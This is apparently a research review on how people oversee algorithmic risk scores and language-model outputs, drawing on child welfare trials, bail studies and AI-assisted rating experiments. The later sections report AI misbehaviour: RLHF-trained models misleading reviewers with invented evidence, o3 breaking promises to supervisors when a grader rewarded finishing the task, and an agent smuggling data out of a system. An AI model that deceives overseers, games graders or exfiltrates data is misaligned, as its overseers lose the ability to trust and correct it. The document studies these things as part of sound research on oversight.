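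Five screeners said they deliberately took into account that people report Black families more readily, sometimes over trivial matters. But most workers described the smaller racial gap as a side effect of looking at the whole situation. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a GroupLens blog post about the study, quotes a worker who looked at parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and considered a prison term from ten years ago irrelevant.

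The workers may sincerely believe these explanations, but the explanations may still not account for the figures. The decisions in the dataset were made from 2016 to 2018, while the interviews took place at least three years later, when the county was using a different version of the tool. The researchers had also shown the workers statistics on the racial gap before asking how it arose. The researchers' direct observations are better evidence, but they cover only seven recommendations by screeners and 14 decisions by supervisors.

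The organisation's influence also makes the county's records harder to interpret. If a screener accepts a score because an override means more paperwork or an awkward conversation, the data will record agreement even though the screener disagreed.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested whether children fare better when workers can see a score and are free to ignore it. The trial ran in one of Colorado's largest counties between November 2020 and March 2022 and included 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. Households were randomly assigned to have their scores visible to workers or not, and they normally kept that assignment if someone reported them again.

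In this county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to discuss new reports. One member looks up records, another takes notes, and the team must decide unanimously. After someone read out the allegation, the team could open a tool that, like the AFST, scored each child's risk of removal from 1 to 20. The model relied mainly on the family's earlier contact with child protection, which the workers could also look up, and did not use the new allegation.

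The teams did not have to open the tool or follow it. The notes contain a score for 73 per cent of the children for whom one was available, so the teams looked at the score for at least that share.

Before the trial, the workers were trained with examples of why they should not decide by the score alone. A child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would need an investigation whatever the score. A child with a long history might score high, but the team should not investigate if the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

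*Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a rehearsal in a Colorado county that was introducing a similar model. Nineteen screeners, in three teams, discussed real past referrals and their scores, then explained how they had used each score. The aim was to find out what made the scores hard to use, but the format would also suit a training course.

Grimon and Mills measured harm to children by linking the county's files to statewide hospital records. They had chosen in advance six kinds of hospital visit that earlier research had associated with maltreatment. The table gives the average number of visits per child. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect.

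| Type of visit | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Emergency, urgent or trauma admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

Injury admissions fell from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. None of the six results in the table is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, but all are in the same direction. An index that combines them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had not specified in advance how they would combine the measures, but several other ways of combining them gave similar results. Outcomes did not improve for children whose teams tried to look up a score and could not get one,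 which is what one would expect if the score itself caused the improvement.

The teams achieved this while their investigation rate stayed at about 30 per cent. They also did not become more likely to investigate children with high scores, so they must have chosen differently among families with similar scores.

Two further results support this. The children whom teams left alone came to less harm when the team could see a score. Random assignment meant that children in the two groups faced about the same danger at the start, so the teams with scores had apparently picked safer families to leave alone. Investigators, who did not see the scores, also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6 per cent in the control group.

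### What the discussion notes add

The notes offer some evidence about how the score helped. Grimon and Mills used software to sort the notes into 131 topics and then predict from the topics whether a team had seen a score. Given one discussion with a score and one without, the software would have correctly identified the one with a score about 55 times in 100, so the discussions differed only slightly.

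The researchers also searched the notes for particular words. The notes mentioned siblings or custody in about 63 per cent of cases with the score and 59 per cent without it. Words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", appeared in about 69 per cent of cases with the score and 65 per cent without it. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's past, so the team could focus more on what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in difficult cases, such as those whose notes contained question marks or words like "unclear".

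If this explanation is right, the teams were practicing critical use, since they treated the score as a summary of the records and asked what the new allegation added. But the differences in wording are small, and the researchers chose the words themselves. They also can't rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well, whatever number it showed.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

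State law did not allow the algorithm alone to decide which families to investigate, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had. They used the control group, in which teams had chosen whom to investigate without seeing a score, and assumed that the algorithm would have selected the 30 per cent of children with the highest scores. The table illustrates the method with invented numbers for 100 children.

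| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not |
|---|---|---|
| **Team investigated** | 10 children: outcome known | 20 children: assume they would have been no worse off without a visit |
| **Team did not** | 20 children: assume a visit would have reduced harm by a chosen amount | 50 children: outcome known |

The assumption about the 20 children in the top right favours the algorithm, because some of them probably did benefit from the team's visit. For the 20 in the bottom left, the researchers tried a range of possible benefits.

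Even with this advantage, the algorithm alone did slightly worse than the teams with the score, assuming visits had an effect of realistic size, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills conclude that people with the tool probably outperformed the algorithm. A safer conclusion is that the teams did about as well as a generous estimate of what the algorithm could have achieved.

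The researchers also considered a rule that would make investigations compulsory above a certain score. Among children who scored 20 but were not investigated, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when teams worked without the tool, and 0.1 above when they had it. Teams with the tool had apparently already found most of the high-scoring children whom the rule would have protected.

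### What hospital records can check

Hospital records are valuable here because the model's developers did not use them and the teams did not decide who went to hospital. The records also cover children whom nobody investigated, so they avoid the worst of the selective labels problem.

But they are still a proxy that misses many hungry or frightened children, and doctors rarely record maltreatment even when it is present. An investigation can also send a child to hospital for an untreated condition, which would look like harm, so Grimon and Mills ignored the first 30 days. They also found no change in total hospital visits, so the improvement probably didn't come from families becoming less willing to seek care.

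The researchers found no detectable effect on removals, the outcome the model predicts, although the trial was too small to reveal even a fairly large effect. A county that had judged the tool by removals would have seen no benefit.

The trial didn't test whether the training helped. It randomised only whether a score was available, and the same pool of workers, with the same preparation, handled families with and without scores. The gain might have depended on the training, the workers' experience, deciding in teams or their knowledge of what the model left out. At the end of the trial, supervisors still remembered that the score summarised only a family's history, which suggests that they had retained this part of the preparation.

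When the Colorado teams couldn't see the score, they investigated Black children with low scores far more often than other children with low scores. The difference largely disappeared when they could see it. The algorithm seems to have helped these workers narrow a racial gap in their own decisions, whereas in Allegheny workers had kept the algorithm from widening the gap. But only 170 of the children in the Colorado trial were Black, so this result is tentative.

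### Judges who overrule risk scores

Studies of American judges are less encouraging. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) examined bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges see a risk score and a recommendation. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, judges disagreed with the recommendations in ways that made bail decisions more racially unequal than both the algorithm's advice and the judges' own decisions before they had the scores.

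De-Arteaga and colleagues report two causes: judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges more often overrode a low or moderate score when the defendant was Black. These findings show that overrides can increase inequality as well as reduce it, but they do not measure how accurate the overrides were.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90 per cent of the judges they studied were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 per cent were more accurate. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random.

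To see how to estimate this, suppose a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 160 of them miss court or commit a new offence. The algorithm would also have released 800, including 700 of the same people. Of those 700, 110 missed court or committed a new offence. The judge detained the other 100 people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved.

Researchers can estimate the missing figure, as in Rambachan's study, from the behaviour of similar defendants whom more lenient judges released. Suppose they estimate that the 100 people the judge detained against the algorithm's advice would have accounted for 20 failures. The 100 she released against its advice accounted for 50, so her overrides raised the total from 130 failures to 160.

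Judges can also correct errors unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human mistakes had made some recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient in cases of violent crime. The hotline screeners, by contrast, were better at correcting scores that were too low. Perhaps people look harder for an error when it could harm the person they are responsible for, whether a child or a defendant.

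### Why the results may differ

The results differ partly because the researchers made different comparisons. The Colorado trial compared teams that had a score with teams that did not, while the bail study compared judges' overrides with the algorithm's advice. A judge could override badly and still make better decisions with the score than without it. The Colorado estimate for the algorithm alone is closer to the bail study's comparison, and the difference between people and the algorithm there was too small to be conclusive.

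Risk is also a larger part of a bail decision than of a child protection decision. A judge deciding on bail mainly considers whether the defendant will fail to appear or offend again, which an algorithm can predict directly. A child protection team has to judge whether a visit would help. Many of the Colorado children with the highest scores had been investigated within the past year, so another visit might have achieved little. Ranking families by risk covers only part of the team's decision, which leaves more room for people to improve on the algorithm.

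Private information may matter too. The Colorado teams heard an allegation that they knew the model could not use. Judges also have information from court that the algorithm lacks, but it may be a poor guide to behaviour. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the more successful judges made better use of relevant private information and reacted less strongly to striking events. Finally, the social workers had to persuade their colleagues, while a judge usually decides alone. Grimon and Mills think that working in groups may have contributed to the tool's success, but they could not test this because all of their teams worked this way.

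Angelova and colleagues' result also makes it risky to train novices to match experienced staff as a group, because a novice who learned to override like the typical judge would override badly too. Workers in the Colorado trial could vary in a similar way, which the average wouldn't show. About 170 workers took part in the discussions, in teams whose membership changed from day to day, so the trial can't be used to identify which of them a new colleague should learn from.

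## Experiments with people who check the outputs of language models

People who check the outputs of language models have more to read and more places to look for a mistake than people who make one decision based on a risk score, which is a single number. The output may be a paragraph with one false sentence, a program that fails on unusual inputs, or a list of steps that an AI agent (a model that can use software and other tools) plans to carry out.

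These reviewers do three main kinds of work. Some rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train the model to give more answers that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some check the facts in a text before anyone relies on it. Others approve or block an agent's actions, such as sending an email or deleting files. Most of the experiments use tasks with an answer key, although much of this work doesn't have one.

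### Raters who corrected fewer errors with an AI's help

Reviewers who find an output hard to check can ask an AI for help. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of help on 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Others tested factual knowledge, cultural knowledge and reasoning. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people recruited online. For each question, three people answered without help and three others answered with each kind of help. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

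In one version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. Raters saw the answers in random order and did not know which one the model had rated most likely. In the other version, Google's Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

The groups' overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5 per cent without help to 61.7 per cent with the candidate answers and 64.5 per cent with the smaller questions. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it worked alone, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent without help to 20.6 per cent with Sonnet's candidate answers. On the questions that Gemini got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with Gemini's help.

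The table converts these percentages into correct answers per 1,000 questions. Sonnet alone would get about 653 right and Gemini about 634.

| | Correct where the model was right | Correct where the model was wrong | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with Sonnet** | | | |
| No help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Sonnet's candidate answers | 546 | 71 | 617 |
| **Compared with Gemini** | | | |
| No help | 493 | 132 | 625 |
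| Gemini's smaller questions | 565 | 80 | 645 |

With Sonnet's candidates, the groups gained 48 correct answers on questions that Sonnet could already answer, but lost 56 on questions that it could not, falling from 127 to 71. An organisation that already has Sonnet's answers needs reviewers who are right where Sonnet is wrong. Gemini's help raised the total number of correct answers by 20, so a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have judged it a success, even though the groups corrected 52 fewer of Gemini's errors.

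For the raters without help, "corrected" means only that their own answers were right where the model's was wrong. They never saw the model's answer, so they did not spot its errors.

The comparison also wasn't randomised. Shi and colleagues recruited separately for each condition, so more careful people may have signed up for one than for another. But accuracy rose on questions the model got right and fell on questions it got wrong, as one would expect if people were adopting its answers. A difference in care or ability should have moved accuracy in the same direction on both. A difference in tools may explain some of the loss in accuracy. Sonnet's candidates lowered the groups' accuracy on one set of factual questions by 26.3 percentage points, but Sonnet couldn't search the web when it was helping raters, as it could when the researchers tested it alone on factual questions.

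Showing raters alternative answers did little to protect them when the model's first choice was wrong. On the questions about deception, Sonnet sometimes ranked a wrong answer first but also listed the correct one. Raters who picked a listed answer in these cases chose the correct one only 11 per cent of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so the reasons given beside the answers probably influenced them.

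One question concerned an AI trading agent that had bought shares after receiving insider tips. Its report to its manager mentioned the tips, so the answer key classed the report as not deceptive. All three unassisted raters agreed with the key. Sonnet offered both verdicts as candidates but made a fuller case for deception, and all three assisted raters chose deception. They were less confident on average than the unassisted raters, so they seem to have followed the model despite doubts.

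The questions about the household robot most closely resemble the work of people who approve actions. Without help, the groups correctly rejected 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans that were spelled out in detail. They rejected 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's, but became more accurate on safe plans. The help apparently made them more willing to approve plans. However, these were written plans, and someone who approves a live agent's actions may be more cautious or more hurried.

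An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), found a milder pattern. People saw the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on the questions where the model was least confident, and accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could easily be due to chance. This help therefore neither clearly improved nor clearly damaged people's ability to correct errors. Splitting questions into parts did not improve the detection of deception, presumably because the parts were about the topic of the conversation rather than whether the AI was misleading anyone.

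Even a carefully chosen answer key can lead researchers to misjudge who relied too much on a model. In one transcript from Shi's collection, an AI agent had smuggled data out of a system. The assisted raters accepted the model's judgment that the agent's behaviour was suspicious, but this was scored as over-reliance because the key labelled the behaviour as not suspicious. When the researchers read the transcript, they found the smuggling that the model had described. The key seems to have recorded whether the agent's sabotage succeeded, which is a proxy for whether the agent behaved suspiciously.

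### Evidence without a verdict

Help from an AI usually combines elements such as evidence, reasoning, a verdict and a statement of confidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated these to find out which caused over-reliance. At Google DeepMind, they built a fact-checking assistant that breaks a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. They tested it on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users. Specially trained raters supplied the reference verdicts.

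The assistant judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, and ordinary online raters judged 75.1 per cent correctly. On the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, its accuracy dropped to 60.5 per cent, and people were more accurate than it was. A company would want people to check these sentences, so the researchers used them to test nine displays against giving raters no help, with a separate group of about 72 raters for each. The table gives the results for two of the displays. The figure of 45 per cent is calculated from the others.

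| What raters saw | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The displays with the most information helped raters most when the assistant was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Raters relied on the assistant too much when they saw its overall verdict with either its evidence and reasoning or its level of confidence. A verdict alone also seemed to lower accuracy when the assistant was wrong, but the drop was not statistically significant. Quotations and search results helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. A rater who sees only quotations still has to decide whether they support the sentence, and may find they contradict the assistant's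 conclusion.

One group saw two complete write-ups, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. The over-reliance disappeared, perhaps because raters no longer had a single recommendation to follow. But these raters also gained nothing where the assistant was right, and their overall accuracy was 64.9 per cent, slightly below that of people with no help. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have ignored the write-ups, which were twice as long as the next longest display. The assistant also had not been trained to argue both sides.

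All the raters who had the assistant's help had read that it could make mistakes, and the display repeated the warning. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus of an hour's pay to raters who reached 80 per cent accuracy, but people still relied too much on the display that showed reasoning and verdicts. As in the Berlin simulator, warning people that a machine can fail did not prepare them well for its failures.

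In a later round with the same pool of raters, people without help judged 82.7 per cent of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. Quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the fullest display lowered it from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. This was not a test of training, since weaker raters may have dropped out and some had practised on other teams' fact-checking tasks. But the results suggest that a display that helps beginners can make the same people less accurate once they are skilled.

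Jain and colleagues got their best result by using the assistant's verdict on sentences where it was confident and, on the rest, the majority verdict of raters who had seen the quotations. Accuracy was 91.3 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent when the raters had no help. Some of that difference may come from practice, because many of the raters who saw the quotations could have taken part in earlier rounds.

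This arrangement works only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong. On the more varied questions in Shi's study, always choosing correctly between Sonnet's answer and the unassisted group's would have raised accuracy from 65.3 to 78.0 per cent. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and answer sources. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever source was better overall. Some of the groups' corrections were useful, but nobody could tell in advance which ones.

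### When the model may know more than the reviewer

Critical use assumes that the reviewer has information the model lacks, as a hotline screener does. But a person rating a language model's output often has only the text the model was given, and the model may have been trained on far more writing about the subject than the rater has read.

Each may still have information that the other lacks, depending on the job.

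| The reviewer alone may know | The model alone may know |
|---|---|
| What the user meant, perhaps from talking to them | The whole of a long document or program that the reviewer has only skimmed |
| Local facts, such as that a "test" database holds real customers' records | Specialist facts from its training |
| Policies that nobody wrote into the model's instructions | The results of searches and programs that it ran along the way |
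| Which of two harms the organisation would rather risk | Steps that it took and left out of its summary |

Suppose an agent asks for permission to delete three apparently unused tables from a company's database. The reviewer may know that the company promised an auditor it would keep them. The agent may have found, in code she has never opened, that a monthly billing program still reads one of them. If its request doesn't mention this, she could check everything she knows about, approve the deletion, and still cause the billing program to fail.

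The reviewer's information advantage over the agent can shrink quickly. Once the company adds its promise to the agent's instructions, the agent has that information too. This is an improvement, but the reviewer then has to know what the instructions contain to tell whether an override would add anything. In the house-price experiment, researchers could tell people exactly which three facts the model lacked. Nobody can give a reviewer a similar list of what a language model's training data left out. She can see which files and instructions the model received, but she can only guess what other information it has.

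People hired online to rate answers have almost nothing in the left-hand column. They don't know the user, the company or its policies. In one of the questions about preferred replies, a user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones. One reply ended by asking about a film the user had watched. Sonnet's notes for raters described this as out of place, and all three raters with those notes chose the other reply. The user had preferred the reply that mentioned the film, presumably because it had come up earlier in the conversation. Neither the raters nor the model had seen that part.

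Jain and colleagues argue that people will remain necessary partly because, where human preferences determine the right answer, people are by definition more accurate than AI. This argument is convincing when reviewers are judging by their own preferences, but weaker when they are predicting a stranger's. On Shi and colleagues' preference test set, groups without help matched the original user's choice only 46.1 per cent of the time, no better than chance, while Sonnet matched it 53.4 per cent of the time. Both might have done better if they had seen the earlier conversation.

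The model's advantage was clearest on a set of questions about bias and fairness, drawn from legislation and medical sources. On the test questions, unassisted groups got 37.9 per cent right and Sonnet got 84.5 per cent. Both kinds of help raised people's accuracy on the whole set by more than 30 points, so training people to trust their own judgement would have done harm here.

Yet people can correct a model even when they have no information about the case that the model lacks. When the household tasks were spelled out, so that the groups and Sonnet read the same words, the groups correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the groups accepted. Everyday experience of kitchens and appliances may have helped the groups, although Sonnet was better at accepting safe tasks, which people sometimes refused needlessly. Across the whole collection,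 the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than either model's did with people's. On seven of the eight datasets, the groups corrected more of Sonnet's mistakes than Gemini did, even though Gemini was more accurate overall.

A reviewer can therefore be useful because she reads the same evidence differently, but this makes her individual overrides harder to defend. A screener can cite a remark from a call, whereas a rater who simply finds a plan dangerous has no separate fact to cite. To check her judgement, someone has to examine the plan more closely or compare many of her judgements with an answer key. Showing her the model's sources could help with the closer examination. In Jain's experiment, the quotations gave raters some of what the assistant had found but left the conclusion to them.

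### Models trained on reviewers' approval

Developers may train a language model on reviewers' verdicts, so its mistakes can depend on what reviewers usually check, unlike the mistakes of the aid in the Berlin simulator. An invented example shows two ways this could make errors harder to catch.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 programs, 60 of them obvious and 40 subtle. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones, or 62 in total. Training the model on their verdicts then removes all but six of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now catch about 13 of the remaining 46, or 29 per cent. They are as careful as before, but their catch rate has fallen because most of the errors with the signs they learned to look for are gone. They also miss slightly fewer errors than before (33 instead of 38).

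In a worse case, the model learns to make its mistakes look right. If 54 of the obvious errors become subtle ones, the programs still contain 100 errors, but reviewers catch about 24 and miss 76, so their approval goes up even though the programs are no better.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this second effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Rewards for the answers came from other models that imitated human judgements. Programs earned a reward by passing the two simplest tests for each task, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers relied on a few simple tests of their own. The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten students ten minutes to judge each program.

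Training made the models' outputs more convincing but hardly more correct. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, the rate at which people approved its wrong outputs rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent in one version of the story task, and by 18.3 points for programs. Because the questions were the same, the rate can't have risen just because training removed the easy errors. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the reviewers' own tests.

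The training set-up had serious faults, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories short. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the answering model could not have worked out the correct answer from the remaining text. The model that judged its answers was not given the story, so training could reward persuasive arguments but had little way to reward true ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

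Wen's percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training misleads reviewers. But a judge who has to reward answers without seeing the story resembles a reviewer who cannot establish the right answer. Training a model on such reviewers' approval may also reward whatever sounds right. The experiment may be more informative about this kind of training than about training in which graders can look up the facts.

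More recently, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether OpenAI's model o3 had learned to aim for what its developers wanted or what its grader rewarded. They used versions of the model saved at different stages of training, none of which had received safety training. Because the two aims normally coincide, they trained copies of each version on invented documents in which the aims conflicted. For some copies, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task by any means and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the others, the documents swapped these preferences.

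Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete its programming task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

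The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 points during training. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern. When the documents concerned only programming style, later versions also tended to side with the grader more, although the increase was small or uncertain on some tasks.

The grader in these documents was an automated program, so the experiment doesn't establish that a model would treat a human reviewer the same way. But the result limits what a reviewer can conclude from good behaviour. The late version kept its promise 91 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A reviewer who saw only those runs would have had good reason to approve them, but couldn't have predicted from them how the same model would act if it had learned that the grader rewarded something else.

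## Whether practice carries over to the job

People can also behave differently at work than in a test. A screener who questions every score during a quiet week of training may accept most of them four months later, when calls are waiting and nobody marks her answers. Psychologists use "transfer" to mean applying training on the job. Transfer is negative when the training makes people do worse at work.

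*Lessons learnt and lessons missed from flight simulation* describes a direct way to measure whether simulator practice carries over to flying. Some trainees learn only in an aircraft, others also use a simulator, and instructors compare how many flying hours each group needs to reach the same standard. Five hours in a good simulator might save two hours in the air, while five hours in a poor one might add ten. The comparison depends on a standard that examiners can measure, such as a pilot's errors during an instrument approach.

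### A trial that nobody seems to have run

A direct test would be to randomly assign new reviewers to a practice course or the usual induction, then follow both groups on real cases for months. A trial that ended with the course could not show whether the lessons lasted.

At a hotline, the trial would also need an outcome recorded for every family, such as the hospital visits that Grimon and Mills used in Colorado. It would need many screeners as well as many calls. If five trained and five untrained screeners handled 10,000 calls, one unusually careful person could account for the whole difference between the groups.

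A search of two large research databases found no such trial. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the registered plan for an experiment, comes fairly close. Junior and expert lawyers draft sections of patents and critique existing drafts, with and without an AI tool, and repeat these tasks three months later. Raters score the work without knowing which condition it came from. The experiment can show whether lawyers' ability to critique a draft changes over three months, but it tests the effects of an AI tool, not of a course in reviewing.

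### Practice and the job compared

Without a direct test, the best available way to judge whether practice carries over is to compare it with the job and consider the likely effect of each difference. The table makes this comparison for a screener who has just finished a typical course.

| Condition | In practice | On the job | Likely effect on her reliance on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | No real family | A child may be hurt | Uncertain, since she may check more or fall back on old habits |
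| Time | Enough to think | Other calls are waiting | More reliance |
| AI errors | Frequent, because the designers planted them | Rarer and unmarked | More reliance as she stops expecting errors |
| Feedback | Immediate | Late or absent | Her habits persist, whether good or bad |
| Supervisors | Not involved | Must approve some overrides | More agreement with the default |
| Model | One version | Replaced every few years | Reliance suited to the old version |

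The evidence on stakes comes mainly from trainers. In *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025) interviewed ten training experts, eight from aviation, one from medicine and one from the maritime sector. The experts said that stress in a simulator does not match the stress of a real threat, and that people under stress may revert to old habits. In a frightening case, a screener might therefore return to an old habit of ignoring the score or of following it.

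Planted errors make practice efficient, but they give a false idea of how often the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

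A 30 per cent error rate in training could leave reviewers too suspicious or too trusting on the job. If a reviewer went on rejecting 30 outputs in 100 from a tool that was wrong once in 100, at least 29 of her rejections would be mistakes. If she noticed no errors for several weeks, she might stop looking for them. In Reichenbach's simulator experiment, students who had seen one failure stayed alert through 20 correct diagnoses, but a screener may see hundreds of accurate scores in a row.

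Colleagues can also keep training from carrying over to the job. The medical expert in Pennings and colleagues' study described training in teamwork and communication that staff liked, learned from and used. It still did not become established, because of time constraints and because senior staff who had not taken it saw no need for it. First-year surgeons in *Ticket to perform* said simulator training had improved their performance, but they struggled to get opportunities to use it and felt unsupported at work.

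A supervisor at the Allegheny hotline who has not taken the training course may reject overrides that the course taught screeners to make. The county's data would then show no effect from the training, even if the screeners had learned a great deal.

### Ten seconds to judge a slide

There is better evidence on time pressure than on the other conditions. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. The participants worked alone first and, two weeks later, with predictions from a working AI system. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

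The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who first said 20 per cent, saw a prediction of 40 and settled on 30 had moved halfway, which gives a reliance of 0.5. In symbols,

reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|).

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase.

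Rosbach and colleagues also counted how often the AI appeared to turn a correct judgement into a wrong one. A certain DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so they counted cases in which the expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25 per cent but the final estimate was on the wrong side, along with the AI's. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7 per cent) without the countdown and the same number with it. But the final estimates in these cases were less accurate under time pressure, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the countdown.

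The countdown therefore seems to have made the mistakes larger without making them more frequent. With only 19 cases in each condition, this could be chance. Some of the 7 per cent may be unrelated to the AI, because people who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give different answers. A group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how often this happens.

Relying more on the AI under time pressure can also be sensible. The countdown raised people's average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked alone, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had the AI, so the AI made up for much of the accuracy they lost by hurrying. A course that taught reviewers to resist the AI whenever they were short of time might make them less accurate.

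Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a laboratory usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a time limit on each one. One earlier study found that time pressure increased reliance on automation, while another found that it reduced it. The experiment supports the "more reliance" entry in the table, but a hotline would have to measure the size of the effect itself.

### What people keep when the AI is gone

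If practice with an AI teaches people about the task, they should later do better even without the AI. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 576 medical trainees at a teaching hospital in China. After a lecture, the trainees attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real lung scans, then classified 30 new scans as benign or malignant. In the first of two experiments, the researchers randomised whether trainees had an AI's help in the workshop, on the new scans, both or neither. The AI marked the suspicious spot, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer.

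| AI in the workshop | AI on the new scans | Scans classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 71.0% |
| No | Yes | 75.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 81.3% |

Trainees who had seen the AI's analysis only in the workshop later did 3.2 points better on their own than those who had never seen it. In the second experiment, trainees who had the AI for the first 15 scans but not the last 15 got 87.7 per cent of the last 15 right, compared with 77.8 per cent for those who worked alone throughout. People can therefore learn from an AI while they use it, and retain what they learn for at least the next 15 scans.

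The results on reliance are less encouraging. Among trainees who had the AI on the new scans, those who had also had it in the workshop rejected 15.5 per cent of its correct classifications, compared with 22.8 per cent for those who had not. But they were no better at rejecting its wrong classifications. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of those.

He et al. conclude that the workshop improved trainees' sense of when to overrule the AI, because a difference appeared when the AI was counted as predicting cancer only if its estimate was at least 95 per cent. But this stricter rule raises the number of AI "errors" from five to 13, and at least eight of the 13 must be malignant scans that the AI had rated between 50 and 95 per cent. A trainee who saw an estimate of 80 per cent and answered "malignant" would count as having overruled the AI, although she had probably agreed with it. The analysis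 at the usual 50 per cent threshold is the better guide, and it shows that trainees accepted more good advice but did not reject more bad advice.

The trainees could learn from the AI because it was right on 25 of the 30 scans. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes how people can also take over an AI's systematic errors. Participants classified 60 simulated tissue samples with the help of a fictitious AI that was right on 50 of them and wrong on every sample with one mix of dark and light cells. A screener who learned from a model of removals might likewise learn to judge families as the model does, including ignoring hunger.

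### Learning how often to disagree, and when

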